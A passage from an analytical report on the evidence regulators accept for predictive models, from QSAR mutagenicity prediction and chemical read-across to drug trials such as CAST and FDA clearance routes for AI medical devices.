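Under M7, a regulator mostly needs to know how far to trust a prediction that clears an impurity. The negative predictive value measures this as the probability that a chemical the model clears really is negative.

Suppose a company applies a model with 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 10,000 chemicals, of which 1,450 are mutagens, the same proportion as in the first challenge. The model misses half of the mutagens, 725, and correctly clears 7,695 of the 8,550 harmless chemicals. About 91% of the 8,420 chemicals it clears are therefore harmless, but that figure is high mainly because 85.5% of the chemicals were harmless to begin with. The model has only cut the chance that a cleared chemical is a mutagen from 14.5% to 8.6%.

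The negative predictive value also changes with the mixture of chemicals. In a collection of published results compiled by the US Environmental Protection Agency, 56% of the chemicals were mutagens, probably because scientists are more likely to publish positive findings. A model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a negative predictive value of only about 59% on that collection. Drug impurities might include a higher share of mutagens than ordinary industrial chemicals do, since chemists use reactive substances to build drug molecules. The 91% from the challenge would then be too high for them.

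### When two models are better than one

A second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. If two models each have 60% sensitivity and their errors are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of mutagens, so together they find 84%. If they miss the same mutagens, together they still find only 60%.

Because a positive prediction from either model flags a chemical, the pair also raises more false alarms. The next table uses the same 10,000 chemicals and assumes each model has 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity, close to the averages in the challenge.

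| | Mutagens missed | Harmless chemicals flagged | Accuracy | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 1,450 | 0 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| One model | 580 | 1,710 | 77.1% | 92.2% |
| Two models, same errors | 580 | 1,710 | 77.1% | 92.2% |
| Two models, independent errors | 232 | 3,078 | 66.9% | 95.9% |

The option that is best for patients is also the least accurate. Whether it is worth using depends on the consequences of a false alarm, which are fairly minor under M7 because the company either controls the impurity more tightly or pays for an Ames test.

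Real models fall between the two extremes. The 12,140 chemicals in the first challenge included 672 strong mutagens, and the tools found about 70% of these on average. No tool flagged 18 of them, and only one tool flagged another 26. If the tools' errors had been independent, the chance of all of them missing a given strong mutagen would have been less than one in a million. Many of the tools were built using the same published results, so they could all misclassify an unfamiliar kind of molecule. Some of the 18 may not be true mutagens, though, because impurities in a sample can also cause a positive Ames result.

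Experts can sometimes work out which of two conflicting predictions to trust. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (2020) discusses chemicals that workshop organisers had picked because they were likely to be hard for models to classify. Lhasa ran its rule-based model, Derek Nexus, and its statistical model, Sarah Nexus. For one chemical, Derek found evidence both for and against mutagenicity and flagged a fragment that can break down into formaldehyde, which damages DNA. Sarah predicted a negative result with 58% confidence. The reviewers noticed that Sarah's training data contained no chemicals with that fragment, so its prediction had no bearing on the danger Derek had identified. They relied on Derek's result instead, and the Ames test was positive.

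In another case the reviewers overruled Derek. It had flagged an aromatic amide, a type of molecule that the body can convert into a mutagenic amine, but Sarah's training data included two close relatives of that amine that had tested negative. They cleared the chemical, and the Ames test was negative. These cases show how an expert can use the reasons behind two predictions, but not how often experts are right, because the company chose which examples to discuss and reviewed the output of its own products.

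Lhasa's two tools agree on 70% to 85% of predictions, and when they agree they are right up to 90% of the time. Disagreements between tools can matter. In 2024 a Japanese health supplement made from red yeast rice turned out to contain a mould toxin, puberulic acid. *Assessment of mutagenic potential of puberulic acid contaminated in red yeast rice* reports that MultiCASE's CASE Ultra gave a 56.3% probability that the toxin was mutagenic, while Lhasa's Derek predicted it was inactive and found no unfamiliar features in the molecule. The Ames test was positive. Under the M7 rule, CASE Ultra's prediction alone would have been enough to flag the chemical.

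Some regulators also guard against false negatives by holding negative predictions to a higher standard of reliability. In its *Updated Scientific Opinion on the risks for animal and human health* from certain fungal toxins, a European Food Safety Authority panel required "good" reliability before it would consider a negative Ames prediction but only "moderate" reliability for a positive one. The panel reasoned that a negative prediction has to rule out every possible way of causing mutations.

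### When the laboratory test is wrong

In all these scores, a prediction counts as wrong if it differs from the Ames result on file. The Ames test is the reference test, the accepted measurement for judging new methods, but it is sometimes wrong too.

Some false positives in the Ames test come from the solvent. Technicians often dissolve the chemical in DMSO, which reacts with acyl halides to form a by-product that causes mutations. In one study, 15 of 18 acyl and sulfonyl halides that had tested positive in DMSO were negative in a different solvent. The first Ames/QSAR challenge included more than 300 chemicals of this type, and 40% of them were classed as mutagens. Honma and colleagues could not tell how many of these were genuine mutagens, because they did not know which solvent the laboratories had used.

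Other errors come from turning an unclear result into a yes or no. Four laboratories in a US validation programme tested 4′-(chloroacetyl)acetanilide and got inconsistent positive results in a single strain of bacteria. The official database lists the chemical as a mutagen. Derek and a statistical model predicted that it was not, and their predictions were counted as wrong even though they may well be correct.

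For the second challenge, the Japanese institute reread 1,565 of the original test reports and changed the classification of 60 chemicals. It reviewed all 1,549 recorded positives for which it still had a report and changed 44, some of them only from strong mutagen to ordinary mutagen. The other 16 were recorded negatives that most of the models had predicted to be positive, and the institute changed all 16. Disagreement between the models and the laboratory was therefore a useful warning that the laboratory result might be wrong.

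But the institute's choice of reports also favoured the models. It did not reread the other 9,129 available negative reports, so it would have missed any mistakes that the tools and the laboratory shared. Correcting a reference test only where a model disagrees with it tends to make the model look better. A fairer check would also include a random sample of cases where the two agree.

A simple calculation shows how much reference-test error can matter. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer for a fraction e of chemicals, at the same rate for mutagens and harmless chemicals, and two laboratories make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

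agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If two laboratories agree on 85% of results, and their errors are independent and equally frequent, each is wrong about 8% of the time. Even a perfect model would then agree with one laboratory only 92% of the time, and the other 8% would be counted as the model's mistakes. A model that agreed with the laboratory 80% of the time would be right about 86% of the time, if its errors were independent of the laboratory's.

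Random errors in a laboratory test make a model look less accurate than it is, but errors that the model has learned to copy from the test make it look more accurate. For example, a model trained on acyl halides tested in DMSO will predict that the next acyl halide is positive. If the next laboratory also uses DMSO, its result will agree with the model's prediction, and both may be wrong.

Even a flawless Ames test would not measure cancer in people. About 87% of chemicals that test positive cause cancer in rats or mice, and the test misses carcinogens that work without causing mutations. ICH accepts that the test misses these carcinogens because they usually have a safe dose well above the amounts found as impurities.

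### A claim to beat animal tests

In 2018, a group led from Johns Hopkins University made the strongest claim for toxicity models. Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues said that their models could do better than repeating the animal tests that regulators relied on (*Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR) Outperforming Animal Test Reproducibility*).

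Researchers searched the safety files that companies had submitted to the European Chemicals Agency on about 10,000 chemicals for cases where the same chemical had gone through the same standard test more than once. Six kinds of test, including ones for skin and eye irritation, each had repeat results for at least 350 chemicals. A repeat gave the same answer 78% to 96% of the time, depending on the test, but it picked out only 50% to 87% of the toxic chemicals. The average balanced accuracy of a repeated test was 81%.

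The models automated read-across, which means predicting a chemical's hazards from those of similar chemicals. The software listed each molecule's structural features and measured the similarity of two molecules as the number of features they shared divided by the number found in either. A simple version predicted a hazard from similar chemicals' results for that hazard. A larger version also used the database's other information about those chemicals, such as their other hazards. The researchers tested the models by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the data and predicting it from the rest. The larger version averaged 87% balanced accuracy.

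A model trained on animal tests can be more accurate than a single test because it combines results from many similar chemicals, which can average out some of the chance errors. If repeated tests agree 81% of the time, and toxic and harmless chemicals are equally common, the formula above gives a ceiling of about 89% for a perfect model. A score of 87% is below that ceiling. It means that the model matched the recorded results more often than a second test did, but not that the model was better at predicting harm to people.

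In a comment called *Oy Vey!* (2019), Alves, Borba and colleagues, several of them QSAR specialists, criticised the quality of the RASAR group's data and the way it had built and checked its models, and complained that outsiders could not reproduce the work. The RASAR group answered in *Missing the Difference Between Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in RASAR Versus Traditional QSAR* (2019). As the title suggests, they thought their critics were judging a method for very large data sets by the standards of traditional QSAR, in which modellers clean a much smaller set of results by hand.

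In a large dataset, a few random errors matter little, but size does not help if many of the results come from the kind of reasoning the model is meant to replace. European law allows companies to fill gaps in their safety files with read-across and QSAR predictions, and some of the hazard labels in the RASAR data were based on these instead of on a test of the chemical itself.

Suppose a company never tested chemical A and gave it the same label as a similar chemical, B. When the researchers hold back A's label and use the model to predict it, the model finds B and gives the same answer. Cross-validation counts this as a success, although nobody has tested A on an animal. If a fifth of the labels were copied this way and the model got all of them right, it would need only about 84% accuracy on the rest to average 87%. On those remaining labels, its lead over repeated animal tests would be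 about three percentage points instead of six.

The 81% may also understate the reliability of the animal tests. It comes from chemicals that companies tested more than once, and a company has more reason to repeat a test if the first result was unclear. The repeated chemicals may therefore have been harder to classify than the mixture used to test the models. A stricter comparison would score the models and the repeat tests on the same chemicals, using only labels from actual tests. It would also keep whole groups of similar chemicals out of the training data, so that the models could not copy the label of a near neighbour.

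## When do regulators of chemicals and medicines still ask for a mechanism?

Models that predict mutations could do without a known mechanism partly because they predict the result of one fairly cheap laboratory test, and regulators can compare the predictions with thousands of past results. Birth defects and the effects of years of exposure are harder to test for, so there are far fewer results to compare. For these harms, regulators of chemicals usually want to know why a prediction should hold. Medicines regulators will approve a drug even if nobody knows how it works, if patients did better on it in a well-run trial.

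### Reasoning from one chemical to another

Read-across predicts the toxicity of an untested chemical from tests on a similar one. A company may argue from one or two close relatives or from a trend across a whole group. The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH (2006), requires companies to submit safety data on the substances they make or import, and lets them use read-across in place of some tests. *Grouping and read-across (human health) ECHA perspectives from REACH and CLP* (Cartlidge, 2025) reports that about 75% of companies' files contain read-across for at least one property. For repeated-dose toxicity, European regulators do not yet accept any cell-based method or QSAR (a model that predicts toxicity from chemical structure) as a full replacement for the standard animal test.

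Chemicals with similar structures can have different effects. Pentane, hexane and heptane are chains of five, six and seven carbon atoms. The body converts hexane into 2,5-hexanedione, which damages the nerves in the hands and feet, while pentane and heptane cause little or no such damage. Hexane would fall within the applicability domain of a model based on the other two, and the model would fail to predict the nerve damage. Toxicologists call such a large difference in effect between similar chemicals an activity cliff. Cronin and Schultz (2026), in *Read-across for toxicological data gap filling*, write that nobody knows how common these cliffs are, and that numerical measures of similarity tend to miss them because the measures are not based on mechanisms.

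REACH therefore requires more than a resemblance. In 2014 the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) ruled that companies should explain "how and why" the similar properties result from the similar structure (*Board of Appeal's latest decision emphasises the importance of fully justifying read-across*, 2014). ECHA then published the method its assessors use, the *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017), now in its second version. The assessor first places the case in one of six scenarios, which differ in whether the company argues from one similar chemical or a group, whether the effect varies in strength across the group, and why the company expects the chemicals to act alike. The company may expect this because the body turns them into the same substance, or because different substances have the same kind of effect.

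Each scenario has its own list of points to check. For the simplest, in which a source and a target turn into the same substance, ECHA lists nine, and five of them depend on the proposed mechanism. For example, a manufacturer may have a birth-defect study on an alcohol but none on an ester that the body splits into that alcohol and an acid. An assessor will want to know how quickly and completely the body splits the ester, because any that stays intact may reach the fetus, and the alcohol study cannot rule out harm from that. The acid needs its own evidence. Shorter studies on the ester and the alcohol should also show the same effects, since a difference would suggest that something besides the proposed mechanism is involved.

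Those shorter "bridging" studies are behavioural evidence, because they record what happens to animals without following the chemistry. ECHA uses them to check the mechanism the company has proposed. For a group made up mainly of chemicals that companies make or import at 100 tonnes a year or more, Cartlidge gives a rule of thumb that 30–50% of the more demanding studies should be done on the registered substances themselves. Companies can justify a different share, for example if the group has many members.

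### How often ECHA accepts the argument

Before running certain animal tests, a company must ask ECHA for permission, and it can propose to test one substance and apply the result to another, an approach called read-across. Between 2008 and August 2023, ECHA published decisions on 304 such arguments and accepted 49% of them. It accepted arguments based on a group of substances more often than those based on a single related substance, and bridging data improved the odds. Acceptance at this stage means only that the read-across is plausible, and ECHA judges it again when the results arrive.

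Cartlidge writes that read-across "often" fails to meet the legal requirements when ECHA checks finished files, but gives no percentage. The usual reasons are poor documentation, unclear identification of the substances, weak source studies, missing data on how the body absorbs and breaks down the chemicals, and a weak explanation of why the prediction should hold. Rovida, Barton-Maclaren and colleagues (2020), in *Internationalization of Read-Across as a Validated New Approach Method*, found that many companies had not explained how structural differences between the chemicals would affect toxicity.

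These figures measure how often companies fail to make their case, not how often read-across gives the wrong answer. Measuring the latter would require running the animal tests on both the rejected and the accepted chemicals. Hartung and Rovida (2025), in *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, write that acceptance rises markedly when files meet ECHA's criteria, but this would be expected whether or not the predictions are more accurate, because ECHA applies those criteria.

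### When a mechanism overrides the animal test

The blood thinner warfarin can cause birth defects in people, but standard animal tests do not readily detect them. Several rat poisons block the same enzyme, vitamin K epoxide reductase. Some look rather unlike warfarin but share the fragment that binds to the enzyme. Cartlidge describes how ECHA's risk assessment committee used this shared mechanism and the human data on warfarin to classify the rat poisons as harmful to the unborn child, a danger that the standard tests alone could have missed.

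The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) judges similarity between chemicals in much the same way in its guidance for food and animal feed. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance on the use of read‐across for chemical safety assessment*, start from structure and ask assessors also to compare physical properties, how the body handles each chemical, and the mode of action, meaning the chain of biological changes that leads to harm. Chemicals with different structures can count as similar if they share a mode of action. If the mode of action is unknown, assessors can still use other measures of similarity, but it is less certain that those measures are relevant.

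EFSA had already reasoned this way about chlorate, which gets into food mainly through chlorinated water. There was too little human evidence to set a safe long-term dose for chlorate, but there was some for a related chemical, perchlorate. EFSA compared the two because both stop the thyroid gland from taking up iodine. Chlorate was about a tenth as potent in rats, so EFSA took its tolerable daily intake for perchlorate, 0.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, and set a limit ten times higher for chlorate.

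Bennekou and colleagues want a stronger justification for a prediction of no harm than for a prediction of harm, because a false alarm errs on the side of caution. European rules on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poisons, go further and mention read-across only for dangerous properties. EFSA warns that it may not currently accept read-across in place of tests the law specifies, though a company can offer it as supporting evidence.

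### What FDA asks of tests without animals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is working out similar rules for the safety evidence that companies submit before giving a new drug to people. In March 2026 it issued *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development*, a non-binding draft on how to validate cell-based tests, computer models and other alternatives to traditional animal studies.

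The company first defines the context of use, such as choosing the first dose for human volunteers or deciding how closely to monitor them. It then shows human biological relevance, meaning how the test relates to the human body. For liver damage, FDA expects a model that contains the relevant types of liver cell and performs some liver functions, such as producing the protein albumin. The company should explain how the biological mechanisms in the test apply to the outcomes doctors measure in clinical trials.

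Technical characterisation covers whether the test gives stable, reproducible results and how often it is right. FDA asks for measures such as sensitivity and specificity for the stated use. A method is fit for purpose if it helps the agency make its decision. Where an established method exists, the company should provide data showing that the new one characterises the risk at least as well.

FDA therefore wants both kinds of evidence but does not strictly require either. The draft only makes recommendations, and even an unvalidated method can contribute to the overall case for a drug. FDA's definition also covers computer models, but its examples of human relevance all involve cells or tissue. A company with an accurate statistical model that nobody can interpret would have to guess how to show human relevance.

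### Skin allergy, where both kinds of evidence were available

FDA's example of success is skin sensitisation, in which a person becomes allergic to a chemical that touches the skin. Toxicologists can describe how it starts. The chemical binds to proteins in the skin, skin cells react to the damage, and immune cells called dendritic cells become active and cause T cells to multiply. When the skin next touches the chemical, the T cells produce a rash.

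In 2021 the OECD adopted Guideline 497, the first international guideline to combine several non-animal tests under a fixed rule for this purpose. One of its methods, "two out of three", tests each of the first three steps. Technicians measure how much the chemical reacts with small protein fragments, then check whether it switches on a protective response in skin cells and whether it activates immune cells grown in the laboratory. The method goes with the result that at least two tests share. It may give no answer if some results are too close to the cut-off, and the figures below exclude those chemicals.

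| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two out of three, against human data | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| Mouse test, against human data | 94% | 22% | 58% |
| Two out of three, against the mouse test | 82% | 85% | 84% |

The mouse test, which regulators had relied on for years, flagged most of the chemicals that are harmless to people. But the comparison with human data covered only about 55 chemicals, of which eight or nine were harmless. Wrongly flagging one more harmless chemical would have cut the new method's specificity from 88% to 75%. The two methods' sensitivity differed by about two chemicals.

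Toxicologists used the known pathway to decide what to measure. They also had reason to expect the three tests to make different mistakes, because each measures a different step. If each test were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). In practice some errors coincide. A few chemicals become reactive only after enzymes in the skin alter them, and a laboratory test without enough of those enzymes can miss these chemicals. Toxicologists know to look for this problem because they know the mechanism.

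But the pathway could not show how often the combined method would be right. Each of the three tests measures a real step in the process, but the OECD did not accept any of them alone as a full replacement for the mouse test. Later tests need the same validation. *Validation of the Electrophilic Allergen Screening Assay* compares a newer test of the first step with both mouse and human results.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

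Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and its American label still states that nobody knows how it stabilises mood. The label for levetiracetam, a common epilepsy drug, states that its precise mechanism is unknown, although researchers have found a protein it binds to. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane explained its main effect on pain and inflammation only in 1971. In 2012 Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues estimated that up to 18% of approved drugs lacked a well-defined mechanism.

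Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, but it does not require an explanation of how the drug works. If the mechanism is unknown, the manufacturer has to state that on the label. QSAR models predict a chemical's properties from its structure, and the OECD similarly asks for a mechanistic interpretation of them "if possible".

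Regulators can do without an explanation because of randomisation. Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y₁ with the drug and Y₀ without it, and doctors only ever see one of them. If they compare people who happened to take a drug with people who did not, the average difference is

E[Y₁ − Y₀ | treated] + (E[Y₀ | treated] − E[Y₀ | untreated])

The first term is the drug's average effect on the people who took it. The second is the difference that would have existed between the groups without the drug, for example because doctors gave it to sicker patients. When chance decides who gets the drug, the second term is zero on average. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, and statisticians can calculate its likely size. If the treated group does better by more than chance would explain, the drug caused the improvement, and we can conclude this without knowing how the drug works.

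A randomised trial shows what a treatment does only if it is well run, without many patients dropping out of one group or doctors treating the groups differently. Its result is an average for the people who took part. In this report's terms, the trial supports a tested-conditions claim. It does not by itself show that the drug will work as well in children, in people with kidney disease or at twice the dose.

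In an ordinary accuracy test of a prediction model, nobody is assigned to a treatment. The test can therefore show that patients with high scores often turn out to be ill, but not that treating people according to their scores makes them better off.

### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, shows what can happen when doctors rely on a plausible explanation instead of such a trial. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with more of them are more likely to die suddenly. Cardiologists reasoned that an extra beat could set off a fatal rhythm, so suppressing the beats should save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them very well, and doctors were already prescribing both.

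The number of extra beats was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The investigators first gave each patient the drugs openly to find one that worked on the beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who responded to continue with the drug or switch to a placebo. The drugs had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate in every randomised patient. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. Echt and colleagues reported the deaths in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, after an average of ten months:

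| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Cardiologists now think the drugs slow electrical signals, which can make the signals circle through damaged heart muscle and produce the kind of rhythm the drugs were supposed to prevent.

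In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for a surrogate. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction of the outcome:

P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

The number of extra heartbeats failed this test badly because the drugs affected survival in ways that the count did not capture. Few surrogates pass the test perfectly. Regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence for a new blood pressure drug because many trials of different drugs have found that lowering it prevents strokes. For some serious illnesses, the FDA also accepts less certain surrogates, but expects the company to run further trials to confirm the benefit.

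CAST is sometimes cited as a warning about relying on correlations, but it is at least as much a warning about relying on mechanisms, because the cardiologists had both a correlation and a reasonable explanation for it. They had evidence that extra heartbeats are associated with sudden death and that the drugs reduce extra heartbeats, but no evidence that giving patients the drugs reduced sudden deaths.

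### Do causal claims need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that to establish that one thing causes another in medicine, researchers normally need evidence that the two are correlated and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a hidden third factor, and a real mechanism may make no overall difference because another one cancels it out.

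The two sides interpret the case of Ignaz Semmelweis differently. In 1847 he had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the death rate among mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many colleagues rejected his conclusion, and doctors widely accepted it only after the germ theory of disease explained it. The case supports Russo and Williamson's view as a description of how doctors come to accept causes. Their view is less attractive as advice to regulators, because women kept dying while doctors waited for a theory.

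Lithium is another obvious objection. Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A good randomised trial can also provide that evidence, because once it has made bias and chance unlikely, a real causal process is the best remaining explanation. The reply works, but it makes the thesis much less demanding, because a regulator with several good trials would already have all the evidence of a mechanism that the thesis requires, even if nobody knew what the mechanism was. The details would matter mainly where trials are weak or impossible, as they are for most industrial chemicals, because nobody may deliberately expose people to a suspected poison.

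Some doctors and ethicists wanted AI systems whose decisions people could explain, even if those systems were less accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London replied that doctors often can't explain how their own treatments work, and that confident theories about the body have led them to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. He concluded that careful testing of accuracy and reliability is a better reason to trust a system than an explanation of it.

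London wants regulators to approve a system only for the task on which developers have tested it, and he warns against treating the associations it finds as causes. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the score to send them home would have denied them the care that kept them alive. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rules of a simpler model trained on the same data.

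The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because an unexplained medicine can be safer to rely on than an unexplained AI model with an equally good test result. A lithium tablet made today contains the same active ingredient as one from 1970, and human biology has hardly changed. An AI system may be used with new scanners, patients and record-keeping habits within a year of its test.

### Is a mechanism mainly needed for extrapolation?

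Much of this practice fits the idea that regulators need a mechanism mostly when someone wants to apply results beyond what was tested. ECHA asks for one because read-across applies one chemical's results to another. FDA can approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown because it has already been tested in patients like those who will take it. Three cases suggest that this idea needs some refinement.

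The M7 rule for mutagenic impurities in medicines lets companies extrapolate to untested chemicals without showing a mechanism. The doses involved are tiny, and a company can usually settle doubts with an Ames test. Read-across, by contrast, often replaces much more expensive studies of severe harms. Whether regulators accept extrapolation without a mechanism therefore depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on how different the new case is from the tested ones.

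Generic medicines are a more direct counterexample. FDA does not usually ask the maker of a generic to repeat the original trials. The maker shows that its product contains the same active ingredient and that about the same amount reaches the blood at about the same speed. Normally the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two products has to lie between 80% and 125%. A company can get a generic version of lithium approved this way although nobody knows how lithium works, because the unexplained part begins after the drug enters the blood, and the two products are the same from then on.

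So people can sometimes have good reason to think that nothing relevant has changed without understanding the whole process. An exact copy of an AI model, running in a second hospital with the same scanners and similar patients, is rather like a generic medicine. A retrained version is more like a new chemical in a read-across case. It may have the same design and almost the same training data, but nobody can tell from this whether its behaviour has changed on some important group of inputs.

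CAST is the third case, and it shows that a mechanism can also make people too confident about extrapolating. The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a further difficulty, the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism in rats also operates in people, researchers seem to need to know the mechanism in people already, and then they would not need the rats. Steel answers that they can compare only the stages where rats and people are likely to differ and where a difference would change the result. Comparing a late stage is often most useful, because differences at the earlier stages leading to it matter only if they affect it.

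ECHA's assessors do something similar when they concentrate on how fast the body splits an ester. They can choose that stage because toxicologists know roughly what the stages are. Developers of most large neural networks do not have even a rough list of stages, so they cannot yet say which parts of an old and a new version a regulator should compare.

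## What evidence do medical regulators accept for AI systems today?

Medical regulators will accept an AI system that nobody can fully explain if it performs about as well as doctors or existing products in a test that resembles its intended use. They differ in how rigorous that test must be. Clairity Breast had to pass a large test of its own, but most AI devices in the United States reach the market after a comparison with an earlier product, and the public often learns little about it.

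### How AI devices reach the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, most of which need no review before sale. Makers of Class II devices may have to meet "special controls", which are requirements specific to one type of product, such as a particular performance test. Class III is for the riskiest devices, such as heart valves.

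The class largely determines the route to market. The software company IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices on 5 September 2026:

| Route | What the maker must show | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo classification | The device has no equivalent, but general and special controls can make it safe and effective | 40 (2.5%) |
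| Premarket approval | The device's own evidence, usually from clinical studies, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) |

FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, but a study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* also found a 510(k) share of about 96% among devices listed to the end of 2025. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model by September 2026. The figures therefore cover software for narrow tasks, such as finding a bleed on a brain scan.

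### What "substantially equivalent" means

To count as equivalent under American law, a new device must have the same intended use as an earlier one, called its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics or, if these differ, be as safe and effective as the predicate without raising different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA may request only the data it needs to decide whether the devices are equivalent, and must consider the least burdensome way to get them.

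Suppose a company has trained a neural network to flag suspected strokes on CT scans, and chooses another firm's stroke software as the predicate. The company runs the network on several hundred past scans that specialists have read. It then reports the network's sensitivity and specificity, and how quickly its alerts reach doctors. If these figures are about as good as the predicate's, the FDA can clear the product.

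The company doesn't have to explain how the network recognises a stroke, or show that patients recover better in hospitals that use the product. It may not have to test both products on the same scans either. If the predicate found 88% of strokes in one collection of scans and the new product finds 90% in another, the new product could still be worse, because the second collection may contain more large strokes that are easy to see.

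The predicate may itself have been cleared because it resembled an older product. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, traced the predicates of WRDensity, which uses AI to assess breast density, back to 1991, and some of them used no AI. Small losses can add up along such a chain. If each product could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still pass, the fifth could be eight points less sensitive than the first.

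Kim also argues that "the same technological characteristics" means little for neural networks, because two networks with the same design and training data can perform differently. This is a good argument, and it implies that performance tests are the only sound basis for calling two networks equivalent. But Kim goes too far in describing 510(k) as a route with no testing requirements. The law lets FDA decide whether to require clinical data, but FDA obtains test results for much AI software, and the special controls for some categories require them.

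Outsiders have trouble judging how good those tests are. A review covered by RAPS (2025) looked at all 903 devices on FDA's list up to August 2024 and found that almost a quarter of the public summaries reported that the maker had done no clinical performance study. In another review, cited by Kim, 70 of 86 radiology AI systems were less accurate on outside data than on data from their own development. Accuracy fell by 5% or less for about half of the systems, but by more than 20% for a few.

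How much this matters depends partly on what doctors do with the output. Software that moves a suspected stroke to the front of a radiologist's queue seems fairly safe, because the radiologist still reads every scan and a stroke the software misses waits its normal turn. But Kim worries that doctors who see many correct alerts will start to treat the software's output as a diagnosis. They might then give scans without an alert less attention than they would have without the software, which a test of the software alone cannot measure.

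FDA may review fewer of these products in future. In September 2026 FDA's *CDRH New* page listed a notice about exempting radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket notification. If FDA exempts a product, the maker can sell it without first submitting test results. About three-quarters of the 903 devices in the review were for radiology.

### AI in decisions about drugs

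Drug companies also use AI to produce evidence about their medicines, for example to predict which patients will have a side effect. In January 2025 FDA issued a draft framework for judging whether such results are credible. It covers AI used to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used only for drug discovery. The framework has seven steps, which FDA illustrates with examples, including a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction.

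1. **Question.** The company states what it needs to decide. Here, it is which volunteers in a trial can safely go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours.
2. **Context of use.** The company defines what the model does and what other evidence it will use. In this case the model estimates each volunteer's risk, and its estimate alone determines who goes home.
3. **Model risk.** This combines the model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on it, with the consequences of a wrong decision. Both are high here.
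4. **Plan.** The company describes the model, the training data and the tests it will run, and ideally discusses them with FDA in advance. The riskier the model, the more evidence it should plan to provide.
5. **Evidence.** The company carries out the plan.
6. **Report.** It documents the results and any departures from the plan.
7. **Adequacy.** The company and FDA decide whether the evidence is good enough for this context of use.

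If 20 of 400 volunteers would have the reaction and the model identifies 18 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, but two people would still have a life-threatening reaction at home. If the model is inadequate, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more thoroughly, change it, narrow its use or add safeguards, such as having the volunteers who go home wear monitors and stay near the hospital.

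FDA's other main example is a model that checks the amount of liquid in every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong dose could also harm patients, but the factory separately measures a sample of the vials before release, so the model has less influence and FDA rates its risk as medium. Toxicity regulators also judge the same prediction more strictly when no laboratory test will follow it.

The draft sets no minimum accuracy. The company has to describe the model's inputs, structure and training, but does not have to give a causal explanation for each output. In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development, which take a similar approach. They call for a clear context of use, checks in proportion to risk, monitoring over the system's lifetime, and tests of the whole system, including the people who work with it. The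 principles mention interpretability as something to consider alongside predictive performance, but do not require it.

### How AIM-NASH won acceptance

PathAI's AIM-NASH reads liver biopsies in drug trials. In 2025 it became the first AI tool of its kind to receive qualification, meaning acceptance for a stated use, from both the EMA and the FDA.

The tool assesses the liver disease MASH (formerly NASH), in which a build-up of fat causes inflammation and scarring. To measure its severity, pathologists examine a slice of liver under a microscope and grade the fat from 0 to 3, the inflammation from 0 to 3, the swollen or "ballooned" cells from 0 to 2 and the scarring from 0 to 4. Researchers often use these grades to decide who can join a trial and whether a drug has worked, but experts frequently disagree about them.

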